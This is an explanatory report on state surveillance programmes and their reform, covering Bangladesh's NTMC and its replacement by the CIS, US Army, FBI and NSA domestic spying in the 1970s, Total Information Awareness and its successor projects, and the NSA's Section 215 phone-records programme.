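The newspaper's network specialists used the purchase list to work out how the system fits together. Taps on cables and at internet providers copy the passing traffic. Probes then identify which application someone is using, when, from what address and how much data it sends. A decryption platform intercepts secure connections, decrypts the traffic for inspection and encrypts it again before sending it on. Separate equipment extracts metadata from calls and text messages, so the centre could build a profile of someone's activity without access to the content of either.

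This describes what the equipment could do, but nobody has established how much of the population the NTMC watched. One supplier, Spider Digital Innovation, told The Daily Star that its part of the project gathered only metadata and had no option to collect content. Estimates of the cost differ. The newspaper counted about 9 billion taka of NTMC purchases between 2016 and 2024, using import records it acknowledged were incomplete. Tech Global Institute, a non-profit that studies surveillance in Bangladesh, arrived at 6.3 billion taka, or $52 million, for 2016 to 2025. It also found that the state's spending on surveillance technology rose around the 2018 and 2024 elections.

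The evidence of harm is better in individual cases. A December editorial in The Daily Star (2025) noted that an official commission of inquiry into enforced disappearances had documented the NTMC's involvement in several of them. In 2015, someone leaked a private phone conversation between the politician Mahmudur Rahman Manna and Sadeq Hossain Khoka, a leader of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP). Manna then spent two years in prison on a sedition charge. He is convinced that only illegal surveillance could have produced the recording, according to Channel i Online, but nobody has publicly identified who made it.

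### After the fall of Sheikh Hasina

Mass protests forced Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina out of office in August 2024 after 15 years in power, and an interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus took over. United Nations investigators who examined the violence against the protesters called for both the NTMC and the Rapid Action Battalion to be dissolved, according to The Daily Star's *State must move away from excessive surveillance*.

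A year later the NTMC was still operating. It told The Daily Star in August 2025 that some ILIS components were still used for intelligence gathering and investigations. It said its equipment for inspecting internet traffic was only being tested, although it had blocked some betting sites during the tests. A system that shows the present and past location of phones was fully active. The newspaper also asked whether the NTMC still took customer data, including the text of messages, directly from phone companies, and whether it obtained a magistrate's warrant first. The NTMC replied that the agencies using the platform "complete necessary processes at their end".

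In its defense, the NTMC argued that investigators everywhere need some way to intercept communications, and that the ambulance and fire services use the location system to find people in danger. But a rescue service's need to locate one caller hardly justifies copying everything that passes through the national gateways. According to DigiBangla Tech's *Surveillance Study Suggests Two-Layer Transparency Model to Balance Security and Privacy* (2026), a government committee that reviewed the country's surveillance technology reported allegations of disappearances and illegal detention as well as successes against crime and terrorism. The committee nevertheless recommended abolishing the NTMC.

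In November 2025 Bangladesh's interim government published a draft law that would abolish the National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre (NTMC) and require approval from a court or a "quasi-judicial council" before any interception. A senior official told the Dhaka Tribune that the draft "removes the concept of surveillance altogether" (*Govt moves to abolish NTMC, outlaw internet shutdowns*, 2025). The council was originally to have two retired judges and three members nominated by the president, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament.

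In December the cabinet, known as the Council of Advisers, considered a version of the draft but did not approve it, and officials revised it after objections, according to The Daily Ittefaq's *Govt ends NTMC, tightens phone tapping rules* (2025). Meanwhile, 94 citizens demanded the NTMC's complete abolition and asked the government not to give surveillance authority to the home ministry, as The Daily Observer's *94 citizens call for abolition of NTMC* (2025) reported. Despite that request, the advisers approved a text on 24 December that replaced the NTMC with a Centre for Information Support (CIS) under the home ministry.

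The government said the CIS would only give technical help with lawful interception and "will not conduct surveillance itself", in the words of the state news agency BSS's *Advisory council approves Bangladesh Telecommunication (Amendment) Ordinance 2025* (2025). This is a smaller change than it sounds, because the NTMC had described itself in similar terms in August, as the operator of platforms that supported the police and intelligence agencies.

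The new approval procedure was a bigger change. Only agencies named in the law could intercept communications, and only for purposes such as national security, criminal investigation or saving lives. The agencies would need the council's approval, and a committee of parliament would publish a report on interceptions every year. Penalties for unauthorised interception were up to five years in prison and a fine of 10 million taka (Hasan, 2025, *2025 telecom reset*). The ordinance also banned internet shutdowns, which Hasina's government had used during the protests.

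But the council no longer had any judges. Jago News' *Bangladesh bans internet shutdowns in sweeping telecom law reform* (2025) lists its members as the law minister, the home secretary and the principal staff officer, a senior military official. The home secretary would therefore help decide on requests that passed through a centre in his own ministry. The Daily Star's editorial called the reform "largely superficial" and warned that the CIS might be worse than the NTMC. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh* said the government had reportedly abandoned earlier proposals to dissolve the surveillance architecture along with the agency.

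The interim government issued the ordinance on 5 February 2026, a week before the general election. Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, the telecommunications adviser, called it a courageous step. But much still depended on detailed regulations, and DigiBangla Tech's *Telecom Reform Reshapes Regulation* (2026) reported that the government had asked the home ministry to write them.

### The law of April 2026

An ordinance in Bangladesh needs parliament's approval to last. After the BNP won the election, the new parliament passed its own version of the telecommunications law by voice vote on 9 April. No member opposed it, according to DigiBangla Tech's *Telecom Amendment Bill 2026 Passed by Voice Vote* (2026).

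The version passed by parliament gave the agencies more access than the interim government's ordinance had. In DigiBangla Tech's *Cyber Security Statute Strengthened* (2026), Taiyeb, by then out of office, listed "expanded agency access under telecom surveillance provisions" among the compromises. He still supported the law because it banned internet shutdowns and, in his view, introduced checks on surveillance. CADE's *Human rights groups urge Bangladesh to reform surveillance laws* summarises a joint statement by eight international organisations, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. They said that the Act had removed many of the ordinance's provisions on accountability, transparency and oversight while keeping broad powers of interception.

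The eight groups made their appeal around the beginning of August. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on surveillance and interception in Bangladesh* (2026) noted that the government had been in office for more than five months with little public sign of a broader review. The groups asked for an independent commission, judicial approval of surveillance, and publication of the interim government's review of how the state had bought its equipment. In late November, Access Now's *Supporting a progressive digital reform agenda for Bangladesh* urged the government to "restore the safeguards that have been stripped away".

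It is not publicly known what happened to the NTMC's equipment, stored data and staff, and it is unclear how far the CIS has taken over the centre's daily work. The eight groups described the country's surveillance architecture as extensive and technologically advanced, which suggests that ILIS had not been switched off. The law has changed twice since Hasina fell, but the systems that made the NTMC powerful have probably survived.

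Some of the people now in power have reason to know what the surveillance system can do. Under Hasina, BNP leaders and activists reported that their phones stopped working at rallies, and the leaked call that sent Manna to prison was with a BNP member. Iftekharuzzaman, who heads the anti-corruption group Transparency International Bangladesh, said the new telecommunications and data laws largely revive the old ones under new names. He told a conference covered by Bangla Outlook that many political leaders had suffered under the earlier laws and had now enacted similar ones.

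## The United States in the 1970s: Army files, telegram copying and FBI domestic spying

In the first half of the 1970s, the US Army, the FBI and the NSA closed programmes that had gathered information on Americans whom nobody suspected of a crime. All three kept their names and most of their staff, whereas Russia, South Korea and Bangladesh abolished agencies but kept much of what those agencies did. The US constitution stayed in force, and Richard Nixon was still president when three of the four best-known programmes ended.

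The fullest account comes from the Church Committee, which the Senate set up in January 1975 after newspapers reported abuses by the intelligence agencies. Its chairman, Frank Church, wrote that no single administration, party or man had caused the problems. The NSA, for example, copied telegrams under six presidents.

### The Army's files on civilians

The Army began its surveillance programme in 1965 to prepare for civil disturbances in which the government might call on troops to restore order, and expanded it after the riots of summer 1967. Christopher Pyle, a captain who taught Army intelligence officers, discovered the programme while touring a military building, where he noticed a stack of computer punch cards with information about ordinary citizens. According to Common Dreams (2020), most of these citizens had done nothing more subversive than attend a college talk, a church meeting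 or a civic gathering of more than twenty people.

Pyle left the Army in July 1968 and wrote an article, which The New York Times declined. The Washington Monthly published it in January 1970, and 41 other newspapers picked it up. That October, The Harvard Crimson's *The Surveillance Scene Everyone Must Know* (1970) referred to files on millions of Americans. Senate investigators later put the number at about 100,000 people and a similar number of organisations. Their figure is more reliable because they had access to official records.

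The Army started to cut the programme back within months of Pyle's article. In early 1971 Senator Sam Ervin, who chaired a subcommittee on constitutional rights, held hearings on it. During the hearings, the Defense Department banned the military from collecting information on civilians who had no connection with it, with some exceptions. It also created a Defense Investigative Review Council to supervise investigations. DVIDS's *Defense Investigative Review Council Centralizes CI Investigations* mentions another source of pressure, a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. The Army had already cut the programme back by the time the Supreme Court dismissed that suit in 1972. The Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the plaintiffs had not shown that the files harmed them.

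Ervin's staff translated thousands of pages of printouts from what he called "computerese", leaving out personal details to avoid invading people's privacy a second time. Their report, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Army Surveillance of Civilians*, found that the data had no practical value to commanders and that the Defense Department had been right to order its destruction. A history quoted by Free Government Information also concludes that the programme did little or nothing to suppress unrest. It blames a mindset in military intelligence that "saw conspiracy in protest".

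The destruction order covered only the military's own copies. As The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us* points out, the Army had shared its information with the FBI, the CIA and local police, and those agencies could keep what they had received. The ban was also only a departmental directive. Ervin proposed a law to make such collection a crime, but Congress never passed it.

### COINTELPRO

Besides keeping files, the FBI tried to damage political groups from within through COINTELPRO, a series of "counterintelligence programs" that began in 1956. Agents sent anonymous letters, for example, to turn members against each other. The first target was the Communist Party. Orders listed among the Church Committee's exhibits extended COINTELPRO to the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, "hate groups" in 1964, black nationalists in 1967 and the New Left in 1968. The FBI approved more than 2,000 COINTELPRO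 actions in all.

COINTELPRO drew on a mass surveillance system, though it was not one itself. FBI headquarters had opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The Bureau had collected information on the women's liberation movement, conservative Christian groups and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, among many others.

On 8 March 1971 burglars calling themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI took the files from a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania. They sent copies to the press. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, closed COINTELPRO at the end of April. But according to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*, he said only that the centralised programme was over and that the Bureau would decide on future operations case by case.

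The public still knew little about the FBI's COINTELPRO program. Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, had to sue the FBI to get the documents that explained it. The Church Committee later called some of the program's tactics "unworthy of a democracy", in a passage that Alpha History reproduces.

### SHAMROCK: copies of international telegrams

Operation SHAMROCK was probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans, according to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. During the Second World War, military censors could see all international telegrams. In August 1945 two Army representatives visited the telegraph companies in New York to ask for continued access to foreign governments' messages. An official at ITT firmly refused. The representatives persuaded Western Union to cooperate, then returned to ITT and suggested that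 it would not want to be the only company refusing. ITT and a third company, RCA, soon joined.

The companies' lawyers had advised them not to take part. The executives wanted the attorney general to promise to protect them, and they received assurances from the secretary of defense in 1947 and 1949. After that, as far as the committee could discover, they never asked again. In 1948 the Defense Department tried to have Congress legalise the arrangement, but the department did not want an open debate in the Senate, and the bill went no further.

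At first, Army staff, and from 1952 NSA staff, sorted paper tapes and microfilm by hand to find the foreign messages. There was too much material to search for particular content until the 1960s, when RCA's and ITT's telegraph businesses began storing messages on magnetic tape. The NSA could then copy whole tapes and search them by computer, including for the names of American citizens. Couriers took the tapes from New York to Maryland and back every day until 1966, when the CIA rented a Manhattan office for the copying and disguised it as a television tape company. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts were reading about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies believed, without ever asking, that the agency was extracting only foreign traffic.

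Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975, before the public knew it existed. The NSA said it ended because the telegrams were no longer a valuable source of foreign intelligence and the risk of exposure had increased. That month the Church Committee received documents that alluded to the operation, but newspapers did not report parts of it until July and August. Church read the committee's findings into the public record on 6 November, over the NSA's objections.

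The committee depended heavily on what the NSA chose to tell it. As its report was going to press in March 1976, the committee learned from the Defense Department that the NSA had "discovered" a file on SHAMROCK that a junior employee had been keeping.

### MINARET: the watch lists

The NSA took the American names it searched for from watch lists. In October 1967 General William Yarborough, the Army's intelligence chief, asked the agency for any sign that foreign governments were influencing American peace and "Black Power" groups. The FBI, the Secret Service and others then submitted names, and the NSA looked for them in international communications it was already intercepting. It codenamed the work MINARET in 1969. The agency sent out its reports without its name or a serial number and kept them out of its ordinary files.

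About 1,200 American names appeared on the civil disturbance lists between 1967 and 1973, about 950 of them supplied by the FBI. The lists produced about 2,000 reports but no evidence of significant foreign support for, or control of, the protesters. Although the lists targeted specific people, the NSA could find their messages only because it took in everything on the links it monitored, a method the Church Committee compared to a vacuum cleaner.

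MINARET ended because of court cases about other matters. In June 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in the Keith case that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even when it claimed a threat to national security. The court did not decide what rule should apply to foreign powers and their agents. In 1973 the Justice Department found that the NSA had intercepted messages of defendants in a criminal case, and it dropped the prosecution rather than reveal how the messages had been intercepted.

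FBI director Clarence Kelley argued that the Keith ruling did not apply because the NSA did not target individuals as a wiretap does. The committee found this argument hard to defend because the FBI had supplied the names. On 1 October 1973, Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that the lists were legally questionable and that it must stop sending the resulting information to the FBI and the Secret Service. The NSA's new director, Lew Allen, had already suspended distribution in August, and the agency formally ended the lists that autumn. A year later, it destroyed a separate set of foreign intelligence files covering about 75,000 Americans.

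Executive branch officials closed all four programs, either after a leak or because they feared one. No court or legislature directly ordered them to. This is good evidence against the claim that surveillance ends only when a regime falls. But later officials could restart the programs. The committee warned that the NSA could bring back the watch lists "at any time upon order of the Executive".

### The Levi guidelines and FISA

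Edward Levi, attorney general under President Gerald Ford, wrote new rules for the FBI while the Senate was still investigating. The Church Committee said at its hearing on COINTELPRO that it intended to work with him. His guidelines, which took effect in April 1976, allowed domestic security investigations only of people or groups whose activities involved, or would involve, both the use of force or violence and a violation of federal law. The activities also had to serve one of a few purposes, such as overthrowing the government or depriving people of their civil rights.

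The guidelines set three levels of investigation:

| Level | What the FBI needed | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | An allegation or other information | Check records, use existing informants, and watch or interview people only to identify the subject; 90 days unless headquarters extended it |
| Limited | Written approval, if the preliminary stage had settled nothing | Also watch people and hold interviews for other purposes |
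| Full | "Specific and articulable facts" and approval from headquarters | Also recruit new informants, record the outside of mail and, with further approval, use electronic surveillance; yearly review by the Justice Department |

Under these rules, the FBI could no longer watch a group for years just because its members talked about revolution. It needed some sign that they were preparing for violence. That sign could be a lawful activity, such as firearms practice, according to *FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations* (Keller, 1977), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

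The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, addressed the question the Supreme Court had left open in the Keith case. It created a secret court of federal judges, and the government generally needed that court's order before wiretapping someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. The government had to show probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis in evidence, to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. This test was looser in one respect than the one for ordinary criminal wiretaps, which requires probable cause that the wiretap will produce evidence of a crime. But the court could not treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of constitutionally protected political activity. Yarborough's 1967 request would have failed FISA's test for most of the people on the lists. FISA did not cover most of what the NSA intercepted abroad.

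### How far the FBI cut back

FBI domestic security investigations fell from 21,414 in July 1973 to 4,868 in March 1976, 102 in February 1978 and 38 in August 1982, according to the Senate Subcommittee on Security and Terrorism's *Impact of Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic Security Investigations* (1984). That would be a drop of 99.8 per cent overall, but the series probably mixes two units. Keller gives the same figure for March 1976 but calls it a count of "investigative matters", a measure of workload, and warns that one investigation could involve many matters.

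The GAO's own figures, which Lowe (1977), in *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Conduct of Domestic Intelligence Operations*, presented to Congress, allow a fairer comparison:

| Measure | Before the guidelines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pending investigative matters | 9,814 (June 1975) | 642 (June 1977) |
| New matters opened in the month | 1,454 (June 1975) | 95 (June 1977) |
| Organisations under investigation | 157 (during 1974) | 17, full investigations only (October 1977) |
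| Agents on this and related work | 788 (March 1975) | 143 (July 1977) |
| Domestic intelligence informants | About 1,100 (November 1975) | About 100 (October 1977) |

Some of the decline came from the FBI moving its work on the Communist Party and some other subjects into different categories. The GAO checked related categories for domestic intelligence continuing under another name and found none. The fall in the number of agents and informants also suggests that most of the reduction was real.

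Levi's guidelines were one of several causes of the decline. Pending matters had already halved between June 1975 and March 1976, just before the guidelines took effect. Protest had died down, the FBI had told its offices to concentrate on important cases, and Congress was watching the bureau. The Senate subcommittee still considered the guidelines the main cause of the later decline, citing a fall of 87 per cent by September 1976. The GAO's figures, which use consistent units, show a fall of 71 per cent over those months, still large enough to suggest that the guidelines mattered.

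The subcommittee, chaired by the Republican senator Jeremiah Denton, thought the cuts had gone too far. The director of the Secret Service, which protects the president, had said in 1979 that it was receiving only about 40 per cent of the information the FBI used to supply. Treasury officials complained that the FBI no longer looked into the structure and plans of many radical groups. The objection was serious, because an agency that must wait for signs of violence before it investigates may miss them. But the older system had produced little. In the GAO's sample of 319 cases from 1976, only ten gave advance warning of violence, helped solve a crime or led to items apparently meant for criminal use. Lowe conceded that nobody could measure how much violence the surveillance had deterred.

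### Whether the reforms lasted

In *Curtailment of the National Security State*, Lacy (2019) credits the Church Committee with curbing decades of wiretapping, mail opening and break-ins. The early record supports this for the FBI. In August 1982, more than six years after Levi's rules took effect, the FBI had 22 organisations and 16 individuals under domestic security investigation. The president by then was Ronald Reagan, who had no part in writing the rules.

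The rules were easier to change than a law. Lowe had warned in 1977 that the controls could erode because no statute required them, and the Justice Department unit that reviewed the FBI's cases had already lost all its staff. Reagan's attorney general, William French Smith, loosened the guidelines in March 1983. From 1983 to 1985 the FBI investigated a nationwide group that opposed American policy in El Salvador and brought no charges. Revisions in 2002 let agents attend public meetings to look for terrorist activity without evidence against anyone there. In 2008 the Justice Department allowed them to open "assessments" without a factual basis for suspicion.

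The military's ban also left room for interpretation. In a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, Lieutenant General Robert Noonan, the Army's intelligence chief, told his staff that "merely receiving information does not constitute 'collection'". Army intelligence could therefore accept any report about an American and decide afterwards whether it was allowed to keep it. During the protests of 2020, the National Guard flew surveillance aircraft over demonstrators. The Cato Institute's *Domestic Political Surveillance* treats this as a sign that the military is involved in domestic surveillance again. The flights may well have been improper, but they did not revive the programme Pyle exposed, because nobody has shown that they led to a central file on 100,000 people.

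The reforms kept the FBI's political caseload low for years, but they did less to limit the collection of communications. The NSA stopped receiving the telegrams and stopped searching for Americans on the old watch lists, but it continued to intercept whole international links and to pick up Americans' messages along with foreign ones. Bulk collection of Americans' communications data resumed within 17 years of SHAMROCK's end, when the Drug Enforcement Administration secretly began to collect records of their calls to other countries in 1992. The agency's predecessor had given the NSA names for a watch list. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to bypass the FISA court and gather communications data in bulk, including domestic phone records.

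## Total Information Awareness: cancelled by Congress, continued elsewhere

In January 2002, a few months after President Bush secretly let the NSA gather communications data in bulk, the Pentagon openly set up an office to develop software that could find terrorists in the records of everyday life. Its main project, Total Information Awareness (TIA), was an early attempt to automate the analysis of a whole population's data. Congress cut off its funding in September 2003, but two of its most important parts continued under new names at a research body housed at the NSA.

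### From plane tickets to plots

John Poindexter, a retired admiral, and his friend Brian Sharkey came up with the project in the days after the September 11 attacks. Both had worked for years on early-warning software for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The hijackers had bought plane tickets by credit card, telephoned associates and taken flying lessons, and Poindexter believed computers could connect such traces in time to prevent the next attack. According to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006), he presented the idea to DARPA's director that October as "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism". He soon headed the agency's new Information Awareness Office.

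TIA would have started with records, whereas investigators usually start with a suspect. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes the intended steps. A "red team" of experts would imagine attacks on the United States and work out what preparations each would need. They would list the transactions those preparations involved, such as buying tickets to visit a target, paying for specialised training or buying materials for a bomb. Analysts would search databases for that combination of transactions. They would discuss the matches online with colleagues in other agencies, develop competing explanations and pass these to the officials deciding how to respond.

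The software would pick out individuals only after finding a suspicious pattern in everybody's data. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) points out that TIA would not have needed to collect anything new, because airlines, banks and shops already held most of the records. But the government would have needed access to those records, and nearly all the people in them would have been innocent.

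Several other projects were meant to supply TIA with tools. One extracted links between people, places and organisations from written reports. Another tried to tell terrorist cells from ordinary groups by how their members interacted. A third aimed to recognise people up to 500 feet away by their faces and the way they walked. By the end of 2002 there were 26 projects, with budgets totalling about $140 million for the 2003 financial year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA*.

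DARPA did not know whether pattern searches, the program's central idea, would work, and it acknowledged that false alarms were a very difficult problem. If the software searched the records of 200 million people and wrongly flagged one in every thousand, investigators would have to rule out 200,000 innocent people, perhaps to find a dozen terrorists. In May 2003 DARPA was only beginning to test the searches, on artificial data, and had no results to report.

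Total Information Awareness also funded research on privacy. At PARC, a research centre in California, a team was designing a "privacy appliance" to sit between government analysts and a company's database. It would block queries that could reveal an ordinary citizen's identity, release names only to authorised users and keep a log that nobody could alter. The National Research Council notes that protecting each database separately does not guarantee privacy once the databases are merged, and that the PARC team recognised this and also planned an appliance for the combined data.

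The most advanced part of TIA was a classified network on which intelligence agencies tried out new tools. It had 23 connection points and 320 users by August 2003. DARPA said the tests used only artificial data and lawfully obtained intelligence. But some agencies were already using the network for real work. A Pentagon task force, for example, ran interrogation reports from Guantánamo Bay through software that looked for connections between detainees, and interrogators used the results in further questioning. TIA is not known to have searched the American public's commercial records.

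### The column, the admiral and the futures market

TIA was never secret, and technology journalists had been writing about it for months before it became a scandal. In late 2002 William Safire, a conservative columnist at The New York Times, warned that the government would have a file on every purchase, prescription and e-mail "in the next few weeks", as quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*. He was wrong about the timing, since DARPA had planned research until 2007, but he had good reason to worry about the aim. Poindexter had said in a speech that August that the "transaction space" was one of the significant new sources of data the government needed to mine.

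Poindexter's past made the project harder to defend. As Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, he had overseen the secret sale of missiles to Iran and sent the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. A court convicted him of several felonies in 1990, and an appeals court overturned the convictions a year later. Safire's column called him a "master of deceit". After it appeared, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld barred Poindexter from speaking in public, so the person who knew most about TIA could not answer its critics.

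In early 2003 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. According to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), the amendment barred the Pentagon from putting TIA into use without Congress's approval and gave it 90 days to submit a report explaining the programme. The ACLU described the terms more strictly, as a ban on using TIA against Americans and on any further work unless the report arrived. DARPA delivered the report on 20 May. It also renamed the programme "Terrorism Information Awareness", because the old name had given some people the impression that the system would keep files on citizens. In June, Mark's *Wyden Questions Pentagon's TIA Report* (2003) reported that Wyden remained "deeply concerned".

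In late July the press revealed that Poindexter's office was also studying a futures market where terrorism analysts could bet on likely attacks. Economists thought the idea had merit, but the Pentagon forced Poindexter to resign within two weeks. Wyden said in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) that the discovery gave him an extra incentive to end TIA.

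It is hard to know whether a programme with a less notorious director would have survived. The Pentagon's inspector general thought DARPA was partly responsible for the trouble. He found no privacy violations, but said DARPA should have assessed the effects on privacy from the start, because senior officials expected law enforcement agencies to use the technology inside the United States. DARPA's director replied that the agency was not building a system for domestic law enforcement and that Congress would have to approve any such use.

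### What the law closed and what it allowed

The House bill printed in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) limited only the deployment of TIA, while the Senate wanted to end the research as well. Negotiators from the two chambers adopted the Senate's position. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) directed that the Information Awareness Office "be terminated immediately". The Senate passed the bill by 95 votes to none.

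Section 8131 of the defence budget act of 30 September 2003, U.S. Congress' *108th Congress Public Law 87*, barred all spending on TIA by any part of the federal government. But it exempted a separately authorised programme for "Processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which was described only in a classified annex. Agencies could use the programme's tools for lawful military operations abroad, or for lawful foreign intelligence activities "conducted wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens".

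Congress had foreseen that TIA might return under another name, so the ban covered "any successor program" as well as the components DARPA had developed. But the exception authorised very similar work in the secret intelligence budget. The transfer was therefore probably legal, and describing it as defiance of Congress is misleading. Wyden knew about the exception and took it to mean that the agencies would not spy on law-abiding Americans at home.

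Several less controversial projects stayed at DARPA, including work on translation, wargaming and early warning of disease outbreaks. DARPA had asked for $51.2 million for them in 2004, nearly a third of the roughly $169 million planned for all the programmes. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told IEEE Spectrum that closing the office was a good first step but drove the government's data mining "underground".

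### Basketball and Topsail

Wyden raised the matter again on 2 February 2006, at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on threats to the United States. He asked whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies when Congress closed TIA. John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, both said they did not know. Negroponte's deputy, Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the previous year, said, "I would like to answer you in closed session."

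Hayden had met Poindexter in late 2002 to discuss TIA, and the NSA had joined the test network a few months later. The journalist Shane Harris told Democracy Now! he presumed that Hayden's private answer was yes. That was a reasonable guess, but an official may also ask for a closed session because the subject is classified.

Harris presented better evidence in *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, 2006), published three weeks after the hearing. From documents and unnamed intelligence sources, he found that two main parts of TIA had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research body at NSA headquarters in Maryland. One was the prototype system that tied TIA's tools together. The other was Genoa II, software to help teams of analysts and officials anticipate attacks.

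| Part of TIA | Before the ban | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Information Awareness Office | Ran TIA at DARPA | Closed |
| Prototype system | $19 million contract with Hicks & Associates, awarded in late 2002 | Became "Basketball" at ARDA, funded until at least September 2004 |
| Genoa II | Developed at DARPA | Became "Topsail" at ARDA; $3.7 million contract with SAIC in October 2005 |
| Test network | 23 nodes in August 2003 | Renamed and run by ARDA; the NSA alone had at least 15 nodes by December 2004 |
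| Privacy research | Several projects, including PARC's | Lost its funding |

Sharkey was by now an executive at Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm owned by the defence contractor SAIC. In an e-mail to subcontractors he wrote that the loss of funding had made everyone uncertain, but that "a new sponsor has come forward". The work would now be called Basketball. Another employee reminded staff that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

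The unnamed sources cannot be checked, but Harris also compared public documents from before and after the ban. A Pentagon document on agreements made in the 2004 financial year called Basketball a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system" that would give early warning and help officials make decisions. The 2002 contract documents had described the TIA prototype in the same words. The official description of Topsail also matched Genoa II's almost word for word. Two weeks before Harris, Newsweek had cited two officials as saying that the core of TIA survived as Topsail, in a passage reproduced by SourceWatch.

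In February 2006, Harris wrote that ARDA might have dropped the privacy research or scaled it back. By June, Government Executive was reporting that ARDA had ended a multimillion-dollar effort to build privacy protections and had also abandoned the audit trails, which would have permanently recorded any abuse by users. Peter Harsha, who represented computer scientists in Washington, confirmed that PARC had lost its funding (Harsha (2006), in *Total Information Awareness*).

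Nobody has established whether the NSA used TIA's tools on the data it was secretly collecting about Americans. Two former officials told Government Executive that the agency had tried some of the tools but that the software crashed under the volume of data. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, said the NSA had not used the tools for domestic eavesdropping as part of his research, but he could not say what it had done separately.

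### What moved so easily

When Congress cut TIA's budget, the program lost its name and office, and Poindexter's group lost control of the work. But the software and contractors moved elsewhere, and demand for them continued because intelligence agencies still had far more data than their staff could read. Companies such as SAIC still had people who knew how to build the tools. Like today's AI models, analysis software is also less tied to one place or set of records than the Stasi's card indexes or the tapes that couriers carried to the NSA. Basketball was a successor by the strict definition, since it took over the earlier project's software and contractors.

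But Congress had cancelled research, not a working surveillance system. TIA had no legal power to demand records, no equipment for collecting them and no database of the American population, so its cancellation doesn't show how hard it would be to close a system that had all three. Renaming the programs also didn't guarantee that they would last. In February 2006 an Air Force spokesman told National Journal that Topsail was being cancelled for lack of money, and it was unclear whether anyone was still working on Basketball.

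Some experts thought Congress had made matters worse. The National Research Council concluded that Congress had pushed data mining at the Pentagon out of public view and stopped research into protecting privacy. Harsha's organisation had opposed deploying anything like TIA until somebody solved its privacy and security problems, but wanted the research to continue in the open. He complained that nobody outside the intelligence agencies could now question how the tools worked. Jim Harper, of the privacy group Privacilla, said groups like his tried instead to stop government programmes at the research stage, because they became too hard to kill once they had grown.

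Harper's argument is reasonable, and if Congress had waited, it might have faced agencies that depended on a finished system. But Congress could have stopped TIA without stopping the privacy research. It protected translation and wargaming projects by name, and it could have done the same for PARC's privacy appliance.

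## US phone records: two programmes that ended, 2001 to 2020

When Congress cancelled TIA in September 2003, the NSA had already been secretly collecting Americans' phone records for almost two years. Unlike TIA, the phone-records programme was a working system with trained analysts and a vast store of data. In 2015 Congress banned the bulk collection but allowed a narrower programme. The NSA suspended that programme in early 2019, and its legal authority expired in March 2020.

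### How the bulk programme began

President Bush authorised the programme in a secret order in October 2001, which he renewed every month or two, declaring each time that the emergency created by the September 11 attacks continued. The fullest public account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that examines whether anti-terrorism measures respect privacy and civil liberties.

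In December 2005 The New York Times revealed that the NSA was also intercepting international calls and emails without warrants under Bush's order. The article worried the phone companies, which had been handing over call records without a court order, and USA Today reporters were already looking into the practice. The government therefore asked the FISA court to order the companies to hand over the records.

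The court agreed in May 2006, relying on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain "any tangible things" from a business if they were relevant to a terrorism investigation. Hardly any of the phone records had a connection to terrorism, but the government argued that all were relevant because investigators could not know in advance which calls mattered and their search method needed the whole collection. The court published no opinion explaining its reasoning until August 2013.

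Under the court's orders, certain phone companies sent records of nearly all their calls to the NSA every day. Most of these calls were between people inside the United States. The records contained only metadata, without customers' names. The NSA deleted records after five years unless they had turned up in a search.

### Three hops

A search began with a "seed", a phone number that the NSA had reasonable grounds to link to a terrorist organisation. One of 22 designated officials had to approve the seed. Software then listed every number that had been in contact with it (the first "hop"). An analyst could also look up the contacts of those numbers (the second hop) and the contacts of those contacts (the third).

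The results grow quickly because each hop multiplies the one before. If every number has *c* contacts that have not yet appeared in the search, hop *n* adds *c* to the power of *n* numbers:

| Hop | 10 new contacts each | 75 new contacts each |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 75 |
| Second | 100 | 5,625 |
| Third | 1,000 | 421,875 |

The board used 75 contacts in its own example. Someone at the third hop might have no meaningful link to the suspect. For example, if a suspect phones a garage, the garage phones a customer, and the customer phones her dentist, the dentist's number appears in the results.

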